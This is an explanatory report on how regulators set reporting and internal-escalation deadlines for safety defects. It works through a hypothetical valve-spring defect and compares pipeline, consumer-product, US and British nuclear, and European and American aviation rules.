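# Deadlines for Reporting Safety Defects and Incidents Inside High-Hazard Organisations, and Whether AI Developers Should Have Them

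## What a reporting deadline is and where it can start

In safety regulation, a reporting deadline limits how long a person or organisation may hold information about a danger before passing it on. Regulators set such deadlines for nuclear plants, airlines, railways, pipelines, chemical works and makers of consumer products. Some govern external notification, which means telling a regulator, an affected party or the public. Others govern internal escalation, which means passing a safety concern up to someone inside the organisation with authority to act on it. US nuclear rules contain an explicit internal deadline, while the laws that now cover AI developers mostly set external ones.

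A pipeline failure in Kentucky shows why the difference matters. An employee had found a seriously corroded stretch of pipe and reported it internally, but nobody acted promptly and the pipe eventually failed. In 1986 Congress ordered pipeline operators to report dangerous conditions to the government. When the Department of Transportation issued the detailed rule in the Federal Register (1988), it said a House committee had apparently reasoned that such a duty might have brought officials in before the failure. The delay occurred inside an organisation, and the remedy was a deadline for telling someone outside it. How well such a deadline can work depends on where delays occur.

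### Six moments in the life of a defect

A hypothetical company makes relief valves, which open to let gas out of a vessel before the pressure bursts it. In March a machine winds a batch of springs from wire that is slightly too thick. This is a nonconformance (some rules call it a deviation), a departure from a specified requirement that may or may not prove dangerous. By April, valves with these springs are in customers' plants. That month a technician tests a leftover valve, sees it open late, puts it aside and mentions it to a colleague. In May she fills in a form about it. Engineers study the problem until late July and conclude that the stiff springs could keep a valve shut when it ought to open. That formal conclusion is called the determination. From then on the company has a safety defect, which is a nonconformance or design fault judged capable of creating a serious hazard. The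 vice-president in charge of valves learns of the defect in August, and the regulator learns of it two days later.

| Moment | Date (2026) | Days since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| The defect occurs | 2 March | – |
| A technician notices it | 20 April | 49 |
| She writes it down | 8 May | 18 |
| Engineers finish evaluating it | 24 July | 77 |
| The responsible officer hears | 12 August | 19 |
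| The regulator hears | 14 August | 2 |

The intervals add up to 165 days (49 + 18 + 77 + 19 + 2). If the law gives the vice-president two days to tell the regulator once he knows, he has complied in full, but the regulator learns of the springs more than five months after the machine wound them and 116 days after an employee first saw something wrong. Shortening the legal limit to one day would save one day, whereas halving the 77-day evaluation would save more than five weeks.

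A reporting deadline can do little about the first 49 days, because nobody yet had anything to report. Better inspection is the way to shorten that period, and Congress dealt with it separately in the pipeline law by requiring operators to have maintenance plans that improve the chances of discovering dangerous conditions. The intervals may also affect one another. If a company faces a strict limit on one, its staff may let a neighbouring one grow, and then the total delay falls by less than the limited interval does, or not at all.

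### The parts of a reporting clock

A reporting deadline is a time limit for passing on safety information. It has six parts: the trigger that starts it, the person or body that must report, the recipient, the length, any extension, and the penalty for missing it. Two deadlines of the same length can work quite differently if any of the other parts differ.

US rules on consumer products are a useful example because they set a specific time limit for nearly every step. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, they must do so when they have information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, breaks certain safety standards or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.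 The firm then has 24 hours to report. If it cannot tell whether the information is reportable, it may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 days, and must show that any longer investigation was reasonable. Before either limit starts, the rules ordinarily allow 5 days for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. All these limits exclude weekends and holidays, and the commission last amended them in 1992, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2005).

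If the valves had been consumer products and the technician had been able to understand the significance of what she saw, the news should have reached the responsible person by 27 April. The company should then have finished investigating by 11 May and reported by 12 May, about three months before it did in the example.

The commission applies the 5-day allowance through imputed knowledge, a legal rule that treats what an employee knows as known to the organisation. Once a competent employee has the information, the commission allows about 5 days for it to reach management, then treats the firm as having it. It does not fine anyone simply for taking longer than that to tell management. It also treats the firm as knowing whatever reasonable care would have uncovered, so a company gains no legal advantage by leaving the information with a technician. The general rule is the commission's interpretation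 of a statute, and its wording is softer than a command, since 5 days "should be" the maximum reasonable time. The Code of Federal Regulations uses "shall be" in a separate 1995 rule on incidents of children choking.

One form of extension is the interim report, which some regulators let an organisation file on time while its evaluation is unfinished. Penalties also vary, and it matters who is subject to them. In the US nuclear rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to notify* provides for a civil penalty against a director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify. In the valve example, such a penalty could apply to the vice-president only after 12 August, and it would put no direct pressure on anyone during the 114 days the news took to reach him.

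A rule may set separate deadlines for reporting a fault and correcting it, or it may waive the report if the fault is corrected in time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting safety-related conditions*, pipeline operators still need not report most dangerous conditions that they repair before the report is due. The department reasoned in 1988 that officials have no reason to step in once the danger has gone. Two commenters objected that a quick repair might hide a wider problem, such as defective material elsewhere on the line. The department rejected that argument for most conditions but kept the duty to report most kinds of corrosion even after a repair. The objection has some force for the valve company, which could replace the one valve on the technician's bench in an afternoon and leave the rest of the batch in service.

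### Four places to start the clock

The trigger probably affects what a deadline achieves more than any of the other five parts. Suppose the valve company must tell the regulator within 30 calendar days, and only the trigger varies. The company reported on 14 August.

| Trigger | Clock starts | Report due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 2 March | 1 April | 135 days late |
| First awareness | 20 April | 20 May | 86 days late |
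| Documented discovery | 8 May | 7 June | 68 days late |
| Determination | 24 July | 23 August | 9 days early |

Nothing about the company's conduct differs from one row to the next.

An occurrence trigger starts the clock when the event happens, whether or not anyone knows about it. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports* (2012), a US railway must report within 15 days each failure that makes a signal show a more favourable indication than intended, such as "proceed" instead of "stop". Its great advantage is that nobody can postpone the deadline by choosing not to investigate. An occurrence trigger suits events that are obvious when they happen. It is close to useless for speeding up reports of hidden faults, because the deadline can pass before anyone finds them. The valve company's would have expired 19 days before the technician noticed anything.

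Under a first-awareness trigger, the deadline runs from when somebody learns of the defect or incident. European aviation law sets two such deadlines in sequence. According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, an individual has 72 hours after becoming aware of an occurrence to report it, and the organisation then has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to tell the authority. Having two deadlines makes clear who must be aware at each stage. If a law refers only to an organisation becoming aware, people can dispute whose awareness counts, because an organisation is aware of something only through its people.

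The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has this problem. It gives a "controller", the body responsible for personal data, 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, but does not define awareness. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that the regulators' draft guidance left it unclear whether any employee's knowledge counts or only that of top management. He wrote that employees in some companies deliberately delay telling senior managers, in the mistaken belief that this keeps the 72 hours from starting. This is a single consultation response that names no company and gives no figures, so it cannot show how common the practice is. But it describes how an external deadline could slow internal escalation, and imputed knowledge is the obvious legal remedy. The final version, the European Data Protection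 Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), treats a controller as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has compromised personal data. This moves the start of the clock some way from the first suspicion towards a determination.

Documented discovery starts the clock when the problem is recorded in writing. Discovery is the point at which a rule treats the organisation as having found a problem, and each rule defines it differently. In the nuclear rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (a section last amended on 30 March 2026) defines it as the completion of the documentation that first identifies the deviation. An inspector can check the date on a form far more easily than the date someone first noticed a problem. The drawback is that the 18 days between the technician's observation and her form don't count,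 and anyone who is slow to write things down delays the deadline.

The fourth trigger is determination, and the dispute over the 1988 pipeline rule showed both its advantage and its weakness. The department first proposed that operators report within 5 working days of discovering a dangerous condition, assuming that the field crew who found it would also recognise it as reportable. The industry replied that crews could not do so on sight. Judging the effect of corrosion, for instance, often takes an engineering analysis by someone more expert, and under the statute the 5 days ran from when the operator's representative "first determines" that the condition exists. The department accepted this, but noted that the statute set no limit on how long a determination could take, so a deadline running from determination alone would allow "an unlimited amount of time".

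It solved this by setting two deadlines. The report is due within 5 working days of the determination, and in any case within 10 working days of discovery, even if no determination has been made. FindLaw gives the same two figures for hazardous-liquid pipelines as of January 2025, and the pipeline regulator's final rule made only editorial corrections to that section. For the valve company, a deadline of 5 working days from determination would fall on 31 July. If the technician's observation counted as discovery, the limit of 10 working days would make the report due on 4 May, four days before she filled in her form.

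On 4 May the engineers would not yet have known whether the springs were dangerous. With an early trigger, reports generally arrive sooner but contain less information, and more of them turn out to concern nothing serious. Regulators can reduce these drawbacks. Under the consumer-product rules, firms should not wait for certainty, and they may deny in the report itself that their information shows a defect. An interim report helps in a similar way, because a firm can admit that something needs study without concluding that it is dangerous.

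### Numbers and adverbs

Lawmakers can also leave out the number and ask for a report "promptly", "immediately" or "without undue delay". This lets the deadline vary with the case. A valve that could burst a vessel tonight should not wait for day 30, and a puzzling test result may deserve more than a week of study. But the valve company could later argue that 77 days was prompt for a difficult metallurgical question, and to prove otherwise the regulator would have to reconstruct what the engineers knew in each of those weeks. A fixed number avoids that dispute, though staff may come to treat it as the time they are entitled to take.

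Many rules therefore combine a phrase such as "without undue delay" with a fixed time limit. The GDPR article quoted in Sylvan Assurance's *The 72-hour clock* requires notice without undue delay "and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after awareness. The phrase sets the deadline in easy cases, and the number limits the delay in the others. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* also combine "as soon as practicable" with fixed limits. The US consumer-product statute has only the word "immediately", which the commission interpreted as 24 hours.

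### What the evidence has to settle

To judge whether fixed internal deadlines work, we need to know whether they bring news of a danger sooner to the person who can act on it, and what drawbacks they have. In the example, the relevant interval is the 114 days between the technician's observation and the vice-president hearing of it. This interval is hard to study because the regulator's file will contain the date of notification, but the date somebody first noticed the problem is known only if the company recorded it or an investigator later reconstructed it. Counting reports is a poor substitute, because a rise could mean that people are speaking up sooner, that more things are going wrong, or that staff are forwarding trivia to be safe.

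Reporting deadlines take up engineers' time, lead to hasty evaluations and, if Rasle is right, give people a reason to keep quiet. They can also produce too many reports. When the Department of Transportation proposed that gas companies report leaks needing prompt repair, one large company answered that it had more than 5,000 such leaks a year that it could not locate and repair before the deadline. The department narrowed the requirement to leaks that amount to an emergency.

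## Nuclear power: the rules as written

The American rule on defective nuclear equipment is Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, issued it in 1977. In 1991 the NRC added a deadline for telling a senior officer of the company about a defect, and its reasons are directly relevant to whether such deadlines are worth having.

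### A duty that depends on what an officer knows

Part 21 carries out section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. According to NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, that section applies to any individual director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies components for a licensed nuclear facility. A responsible officer is the president, a vice-president or someone else with executive authority over the work. A director or responsible officer must notify the NRC immediately after obtaining information "reasonably indicating" a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or a breach of NRC requirements that relates to such a hazard. The only exception is for someone who actually knows that the NRC has already been adequately informed.

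Congress thus put the duty on named kinds of people, who cannot use the company to avoid responsibility. But the duty arises only once the officer has the information, so an officer whose staff tell him little will have little to report. An engineer who finds a cracked pump casing has no duty under section 206 to tell the NRC, and her vice-president has none until somebody tells him. Much of the rest of Part 21 can be read as an attempt to fix this weakness.

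The rule covers licence holders, builders and anyone who supplies a "basic component". In a power plant, this means a part that affects the plant's ability to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off site to radiation. Safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting also count as basic components, so a firm that sells only calculations may have to report a defect.

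Part 21 applies to every tier of supplier for power reactors but only to the first tier for fuel-cycle plants, according to the 1991 notice that explains the current version of the rule (enclosed with Jones, 1994). The NRC estimated at the time that the rule covered about 12,000 organisations.

The main exception is for commercial-grade items, which are products not designed and made as basic components. The maker of an ordinary industrial relay does not have to report defects under Part 21. Before a plant can use that relay in a safety system, someone must put it through "dedication", an acceptance process that can involve inspections, tests and a review of the product's history. Whoever dedicates the relay takes on the duty to evaluate deviations and report defects.

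A deviation becomes a defect only if an evaluation shows that it could create a substantial safety hazard, which the rule defines as a loss of safety function that causes "a major reduction in the degree of protection" for the public. The 1991 notice gives examples from older guidance. One is a radiation dose above 25 rem to a person's whole body, or 0.5 rem to someone outside the controlled area. Another is a loss of redundancy that would let one further failure disable a required safety function. Deciding whether a batch of parts meets this test can take considerable engineering work, so most of the time Part 21 allows is for evaluation.

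### From the first form to the written notice

The reporting clock starts at discovery, which Part 21 defines as the completion of the first form documenting a problem, not the first observation of it. The NRC acknowledged in its 1991 notice that "some evaluation must take place" before anyone can complete that form, and so before the clock starts. It expected companies to cover this period in their procedures but set no time limit for it.

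The Code of Federal Regulations requires each company to have procedures for evaluating the deviation as soon as practicable, and within 60 days of discovering it. A company that cannot finish by day 60 must by then send the NRC a written interim report that describes the problem and states when the evaluation will be finished. If the evaluation finds a defect, the procedures must ensure that a director or responsible officer is told within 5 working days. After receiving the information, that officer has 2 days to give the NRC an initial notice by fax (the preferred method) or telephone, and 30 days to send a written one.

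Suppose the hypothetical valve company sells to nuclear plants and its valves are basic components. Its technician completed her form on 8 May. If the company used all the time the rule allows, the dates would be as follows.

| Step | Limit | Days since discovery | Latest date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician completes the form | None | 0 | 8 May |
| Engineers finish evaluating, or the company files an interim report | 60 days from discovery | 60 | 7 July |
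| Responsible officer hears | 5 working days from the end of the evaluation | 67 | 14 July |
| NRC gets first notice | 2 days after the officer hears | 69 | 16 July |
| NRC gets written notice | 30 days after the officer hears | 97 | 13 August |

Five working days span seven calendar days if there is no holiday, so the first notice comes at 60 + 7 + 2 = 69 days and the written one at 60 + 7 + 30 = 97 days. The technician's first observation came 18 days before this count starts, so the totals from then are 87 and 115 days.

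Under section 206 alone, nobody at the company in the example would have done anything wrong, but under Part 21 the company missed two deadlines before its vice-president knew there was a problem. Its engineers took 77 days and it filed no interim report, so it missed the deadline of 7 July. The engineers finished on 24 July, so the vice-president should have heard by 31 July, but he didn't hear until 12 August. He then notified the regulator in two days, as the rule requires.

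The 69-day figure holds only if the engineers finish the evaluation on time. Once a company has filed an interim report, Part 21 sets no deadline for the evaluation beyond the date the company gives. Through the interim report, the NRC will know by day 60 that a company is studying a possible defect, but it may wait months longer to learn whether the defect is dangerous.

### Suppliers and their customers

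A supplier that doesn't know how a customer uses a part may be unable to tell whether a deviation is dangerous. Within 5 working days of concluding that it cannot do the evaluation, it must inform the purchasers or affected plants, who then take over the evaluation. If a supplier needs 30 days to reach that conclusion and 7 calendar days to warn a plant, and the plant then uses its own full allowance, the NRC receives its first notice after 30 + 7 + 60 + 7 + 2 = 106 days, plus any time the plant takes to complete its own first form.

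Part 21 contains no matching duty to warn customers when the supplier *can* do the evaluation and finds a defect. The NRC considered this in the notice that Jones forwarded, and said only that it expected suppliers and plants to keep talking to each other. Other plants can learn of a confirmed defect from the NRC, which issues bulletins and information notices on problems that may affect several sites. The written report must also describe any advice the supplier has given or will give to purchasers. For a plant with a bad valve in service, a telephone call from the supplier would usually be the quickest warning, but whether the supplier calls depends on its goodwill and commercial sense.

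The penalties also differ between plants and suppliers. A licence holder, or a company applying for a licence or design approval, can face a civil penalty for breaking any applicable requirement of Part 21, including the 5-day limit on informing an officer. For an ordinary supplier, the civil penalties section includes only the penalty on directors and officers already described, so a supplier whose engineering department withholds its findings seems to risk little under that section. However, the Atomic Energy Act provides criminal penalties for wilful violations. An officer can authorise someone else to make the notification but remains responsible for it.

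Companies must keep their evaluations for at least five years, including those that found no defect. An inspector can then check whether the company kept to the 60-day limit by comparing the date on the first form with the date the engineers finished.

### Why the NRC set these limits

Before 1991, Part 21 had deadlines only for the last steps. An officer who learned of a defect had 2 days to tell the NRC and 5 days to send a written report. It set no deadline for the evaluation or for informing the officer. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an action plan directed NRC staff to revise the rules to make reporting prompt and comprehensive. The NRC proposed amendments in November 1988, published the final version on 31 July 1991 and put it into effect that October.

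The NRC's main stated reason for the new limits was that it knew of "a number of cases" in which an "inordinate" time had passed between somebody first finding a potential defect and the NRC hearing of it. Staff at electricity companies had also told the agency that they generally thought a time limit for evaluations was necessary. This evidence is useful, particularly because it comes partly from the people the limit would bind. But the notice does not give the number of cases or the length of the delays, so readers cannot use it to estimate how much time the new limits were likely to save.

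The 1988 proposal set no fixed limit for evaluations, but it discussed 30 days as a reasonable time. Thirty-five organisations and individuals commented on the amendments, and more than half were concerned about the evaluation limit. Industry commenters argued that 30 days was too short for complicated problems and would lead companies to report things they had not had time to rule out. Several wanted a reasonableness standard that would vary with the problem. The NRC chose 60 days and added the interim report for cases that need longer. It said companies must avoid long lapses caused by administrative problems or absent staff.

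This was a sensible compromise on over-reporting, although the NRC published no data showing that 60 days was the right figure. A reasonableness standard would have led to disputes, as any deadline without a number does. A company that needs 100 days can take them, but it has to say so in a written interim report by day 60.

At the same time, the NRC also extended the deadline for the written report from 5 days to 30, because companies had found 5 days difficult and could gather little useful extra information in the three days between the first notice and the written report. For plants under construction, it extended the deadline for the first notice from 24 hours to 2 days. It refused an industry group's request for 5 days because a fault at a construction site might also exist in plants already running.

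A year later, in 1992, the NRC's *Request for OMB Review*, a paperwork estimate, forecast 150 first notices, 150 written reports and 50 interim reports a year. It put the work at 2 hours for a first notice and 95 hours for either kind of report, and the total at about 23,000 hours, or $2.6 million, a year, including record-keeping. These were forecasts, but they suggest that a quick call takes little time and that a longer deadline helps with the careful written account. The NRC also expected one interim report for every three full ones, so it evidently thought that a fair number of evaluations would overrun.

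### Deadlines at an operating plant

Operating plants mostly report under two other sections, 50.72 and 50.73, which cover events. Reporting under these sections satisfies their duty to report defects under Part 21, an overlap that the NRC's inspector general later examined in an audit. According to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021), section 50.72 gives a plant one, four or eight hours to notify the NRC of a nonemergency event, depending on its nature. For example, a plant has four hours to report a shutdown that its licence requires and eight hours to report serious damage to one of its main safety barriers. Section 50.73 then requires a written report within 60 days of discovering the event.

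Deadlines of hours are workable here because control room staff usually know at once when something has happened, and because the first notice can be short. The deadlines also cover some hidden faults. Under the criteria set out in the notice from Jones, a plant must report any condition that by itself could have kept a system from shutting down the reactor or removing its heat, and the discovery of a design or manufacturing fault can qualify. A plant that found stiff springs had created such a condition would have hours to call the NRC, while the valve maker could take 69 days to report the same springs. A defective valve that a plant has accepted but never installed stays under Part 21, because an uninstalled part cannot cause an event.

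Each plant has technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be operable, meaning able to perform its specified safety function, and limit how long the reactor may run without it. When staff find such equipment degraded, the senior operators on shift must decide whether it is still operable. NRC guidance expects them to decide without delay, using the best information available. It sets no fixed number of hours, but they cannot take 60 days. If they decide that the equipment is inoperable, fixed time limits apply. Under the standard specifications for many pressurised-water reactors, a plant that loses one of its two emergency cooling trains has 72 hours to restore it and, failing that, 6 hours to shut the reactor down.

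These limits require operators to act on the equipment, not just report the problem as a reporting deadline would. They are also expensive, because a plant that shuts down can't sell electricity. Operators therefore have a financial reason to conclude that degraded equipment is still operable, and the limits apply only if they conclude that it isn't.

The general duty to fix problems sets no numerical deadline. Criterion XVI of Appendix B to Part 50, the NRC's list of quality-assurance requirements, requires plants to make sure they "promptly" identify and correct conditions adverse to quality. For significant conditions, they must also find the cause, prevent a repetition and report to "appropriate levels of management". This duty of internal escalation covers far more than Part 21, since it applies to ordinary failures and malfunctions as well as substantial safety hazards. The criterion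 does not define "promptly" or specify how senior the managers must be. It was in force at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel.

### The British alternative

In Britain the regulator leaves the timing largely to the operator. Condition 7, which is standard in every nuclear site licence, requires the operator to make and implement adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents on the site. It sets no deadline in hours or days. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can require an operator to submit its arrangements for approval, and the operator may not alter the approved parts without the regulator's consent.

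This allows a fuel store and a large power station to have different deadlines, and an inspector can hold each operator to its own written commitments. Much also depends on how demanding the regulator is when it reviews those commitments. The greatest difference from Part 21 is who has the duty to report. A British valve maker holds no site licence, so condition 7 does not bind it directly, and the site operator has to use its contracts to obtain prompt warnings.

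### Part 53 and the rewriting of the rules

The NRC published new licensing rules, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and they took effect on 29 April. They offer an alternative route for licensing future commercial plants, including advanced designs that may not use the light-water technology of most existing reactors. Section 53.605 applies while a company is building a plant or manufacturing a reactor. According to eCFR's *Reporting of defects and noncompliance*, its time limits for evaluating a deviation, informing an officer and notifying the NRC are identical to the 1991 limits in Part 21.

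Section 53.605 goes further than Part 21 in requiring companies to report a significant breakdown in their quality-assurance programme if it could have produced a defect, even if it did not. The NRC already had a similar requirement for other plants under construction, and had argued in 1991 that a bad enough breakdown is itself a kind of defect. The valve company would have to report that it had no working check on wire thickness, whether or not any of the springs turned out to be dangerous.

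The wording of the duty to notify also differs. Part 21 places the duty on a director or officer who obtains the information, while section 53.605 places it on the licence holder, which must notify the NRC through a director, officer or designated person. It might be easier to treat an engineer's knowledge as the licence holder's than as a vice-president's. The change may matter little in practice, because the 2-day and 30-day limits still start only when the officer receives the information.

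Part 21 has barely changed. In the version of the Code of Federal Regulations current on 10 July 2026, every time limit is the same as in 1991. The March 2026 amendment only added references to Part 53 to the section containing the time limits. The NRC has also set a minor section, on who may issue binding interpretations of the rule, to expire on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends it.

More changes may follow, because Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to modernise its regulations. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 21 within the planned scope of two rules, one for microreactors and a broader one called "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight". The NRC proposed the broader rule in September 2026. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026),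 its aims are to remove outdated requirements and make regulation more flexible and more closely based on risk. Comments are due by 9 November, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final version. Including Part 21 in these rules would not necessarily mean a new deadline, as the March amendment showed.

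Other proposals would not change Part 21 but would alter related duties. According to Power Magazine, a July 2026 package covers 17 subjects, including quality assurance, and affects Part 50, which contains Criterion XVI. The magazine also reported that a June proposal for facilities that handle nuclear materials would cut some reporting requirements and allow more time for others.

The notices that section 50.72 requires within hours have been under challenge for longer. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all the nonemergency ones. The NRC received 16 comments. Eleven, from the institute and plant operators, supported the petition, and two, from a private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation, opposed it. NRC staff concluded in a 2022 study that the agency could drop six of the notifications. The NRC reasoned that some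 of these reports concern events unimportant to safety or need no prompt action from it, and that it can follow others through existing processes. Staff had planned to send the Commission a final rule in February 2026, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timetable does not list one separately.

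## Aviation: the rules as written

The nuclear rule makes a company's senior people responsible for notifying the regulator. In European aviation, the duty to report starts with the person who saw the problem, and Regulation 376/2014 places it personally on pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and several other groups. American aviation rules mostly set deadlines for companies and rely on voluntary programmes to encourage individuals to report.

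### Europe's chain of deadlines

The regulation has applied since 15 November 2015. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (EASA, 2022), the EU aviation safety agency's consolidated text, lists only one later amendment to the regulation's articles, a 2018 change to its scope. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority adopted the European guidance in *Occurrence Reporting* (UK CAA, 2021).

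An occurrence is an event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. A companion regulation from 2015 lists the occurrences people must report, sorted by type of work, so a mechanic has to know the maintenance list but not the airport list.

Under the regulation, individuals must report such an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and may take longer only in exceptional circumstances. They normally report to their employer, but those who do not trust their employer's system may report directly to the authority. The employer must pass the report on as soon as possible, and at most 72 hours after becoming aware of the occurrence. If its analysis reveals an actual or potential safety risk, it must send any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the employee's report. Final results are due as soon as they are available and "in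 principle" within three months of that report.

Suppose a licensed mechanic at an airline finds a serious crack in a wing at 4 p.m. on Friday 5 June 2026. If everyone uses all the time the rules allow, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Limit | Latest date | Days since the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic reports to the airline | 72 hours from the finding | Monday 8 June, 4 p.m. | 3 |
| Airline reports to the authority | 72 hours from becoming aware | Thursday 11 June, 4 p.m. | 6 |
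| Airline sends preliminary analysis | 30 days from the mechanic's report | 8 July | 33 |
| Airline sends final analysis | Three months from the mechanic's report, in principle | 8 September | 95 |

The regulation contains no exception for weekends, so a mechanic who goes home on Friday and files on Tuesday is late.

The authority hears of the crack within 6 days, whereas the NRC could wait 69 days for its first notice of the stiff springs. Most of the difference arises because the airline reports first and evaluates afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the crack is dangerous before the authority learns of it. The European guidance allows a first report to lack essential information.

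It also allows some analyses to take longer than three months, because rushing to meet the deadline could be "detrimental to safety" if investigators miss the root cause. The NRC allows interim reports for the same reason. The European version is looser because a company that overruns does not have to give a new completion date.

The authority has deadlines too. According to EASA, it has 30 days to send a first report to the European Central Repository and two months to send any later analysis. Aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU have access to this database, so those in another country where the same type of aircraft flies could learn of the crack by about 11 July.

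None of these deadlines requires anyone to tell a senior manager, and Regulation 376/2014 has no equivalent of the nuclear rule's 5-day limit for informing an officer. The mechanic's report goes to whoever the airline has designated to handle reports independently, usually in its safety or quality department, so the authority could know about the crack before the airline's chief executive does. The airline must carry out any corrective action "in a timely manner".

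### Whose awareness counts

Under the guidance, an individual usually becomes "aware" of an occurrence, which starts the 72 hours, only by witnessing it or taking part in it. A pilot who hears about another crew's near miss over the radio may report it but has no duty to. If two people find a problem together, one report is enough if they work for the same company, but both must report if they work for different companies.

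The mandatory list includes plain facts, such as a collision, and items that call for judgement, such as a fault that "might have endangered" the aircraft. Anyone who suspects an occurrence is reportable but isn't sure should report it. However, someone who honestly judges that there was no danger does not break the law by not reporting it. This is fair to front-line staff, but it makes the duty hard to enforce in doubtful cases, because the authority would have to show what a mechanic really thought.

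The employer's deadline runs from a less certain event, which the regulation describes only as the organisation "becoming aware". In EASA's *Guidance on Reporting System Compliance with Regulation (EU) 376/2014*, last updated in 2019, this means that someone in the organisation has identified the occurrence as one that it must report. Suppose the airline's safety office receives the mechanic's report on Monday afternoon but doesn't identify the occurrence as reportable until Wednesday afternoon. On this reading, the airline's deadline moves from Thursday to Saturday. The guidance sets no limit on how long the organisation may take to decide whether an occurrence is reportable.

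An organisation is also not accountable for failing to pass on what nobody reported to it. The US consumer-product rules deal with this through imputed knowledge, but European aviation law relies on the employee's own legal duty to report. If the mechanic kept quiet for two months, he would be in breach, but the airline's 72 hours would not have started. The airline therefore has less legal reason to find out what its mechanics have seen, although it must run a reporting system and protect those who use it.

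Modern aircraft also record data that can reveal an occurrence the crew never noticed. The organisation's 72 hours then start when the analyst detects it in the data or, if the organisation asks the crew for a report, when that report arrives.

Manufacturers get much more time. An engineer who sees an odd test result at an aircraft factory may not know whether it affects safety, and the factory often has to ask the company that designed the part. The guidance therefore starts the 72 hours for design and production organisations only when their internal process identifies an unsafe or potentially unsafe condition. The word "potentially" lowers the threshold somewhat, but the guidance sets no time limit for the process, so faults in design and manufacture lack the early trigger that works for the mechanic's crack.

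### What American companies must report

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has required manufacturers to report failures and defects since it adopted section 21.3 of Title 14 in 1970. Commenters had suggested relying instead on manufacturers' relationships with their customers and on closer contact with the agency. FAA officials replied that neither could substitute for a rule.

Section 21.3 applies to companies that hold FAA approval for an aircraft, engine, propeller or part. According to FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), these companies must report failures that have already led to a listed event, such as a fire, a brake failure or a flight-control malfunction. They must also report defects that could lead to such an event in products that have left the manufacturer's quality system. A company need not report a bad part that inspectors catch before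 it leaves that system, or a failure that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use.

The company must submit the report within 24 hours after it "has determined" that a reportable failure or defect has occurred. ARSA (2023), a training sheet from the Aeronautical Repair Station Association, reprints this limit with an allowance for reports due at weekends. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets the same limit but names a regional FAA office as the recipient, while the 2023 text names only the FAA.

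The 2010 circular says that compliance will give the agency "the earliest possible notification" of a hazard. That is true only once the company has made its determination. Under the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, a company collects information, investigates the event and decides whether to report it before it files a report. Section 21.3 sets no deadline for any of these steps. Boeing took more than a year to tell the FAA that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft.

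Much of the delay at the hypothetical valve company would fall outside these deadlines. Suppose the company held FAA approval to make valves for aircraft. Its engineers reached their conclusion on Friday 24 July, so the report would be due on Saturday, but the company could deliver it on Monday 27 July. The European 72-hour limit would expire the same day. By then, 98 days would have passed since the technician saw the valve open late. The nuclear rule has longer limits, but it would have required at least an interim report 20 days earlier.

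Airlines have a stricter reporting trigger. They must file service difficulty reports, which the FAA collects to look for faults that endanger aircraft in service. eCFR's *Subpart V—Records and Reports* lists 17 kinds of problem, from engine shutdowns to excessive corrosion, and also covers any other defect that the airline thinks may endanger a flight. Each reporting day runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., and the airline then has 96 hours to submit that day's reports. It must submit a report even if some details are missing. The FAA last amended the section in December 2022.

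If an American airline found the wing crack at 4 p.m. on Friday, its reporting day would end at 9 a.m. on Saturday and its report would be due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 June, 113 hours after the finding and 31 hours before the European limit. The section sets no separate deadline for the mechanic. The clock starts when the defect occurs or somebody detects it, so if the mechanic waits to tell the airline, the airline has less time to report.

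An FAA bulletin weakened this deadline in 2012. According to ARSA, differing FAA opinions had left the industry unsure how to treat aircraft undergoing long maintenance. If an aircraft was out of service for more than 72 hours, the bulletin allowed reports until 96 hours after it was approved to fly again. If the crack had turned up on the first day of a six-week overhaul, the airline could have waited 46 days to report it. The grounded aircraft poses no danger in that time, but others of the same type may be flying with the same crack.

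Repair shops have 96 hours to report serious defects in the items they receive. In 2014 the FAA was about to introduce a version of the rule that omitted the word "serious". General Aviation News (2014) reported that eight trade associations petitioned against the omission, more than 40 industry members supported them, and the FAA restored the word. The associations had a good case, since nearly every item that arrives at a repair shop has a defect. Airlines report less urgent mechanical trouble in a monthly summary, which sensibly keeps minor faults out of the 96-hour reports.

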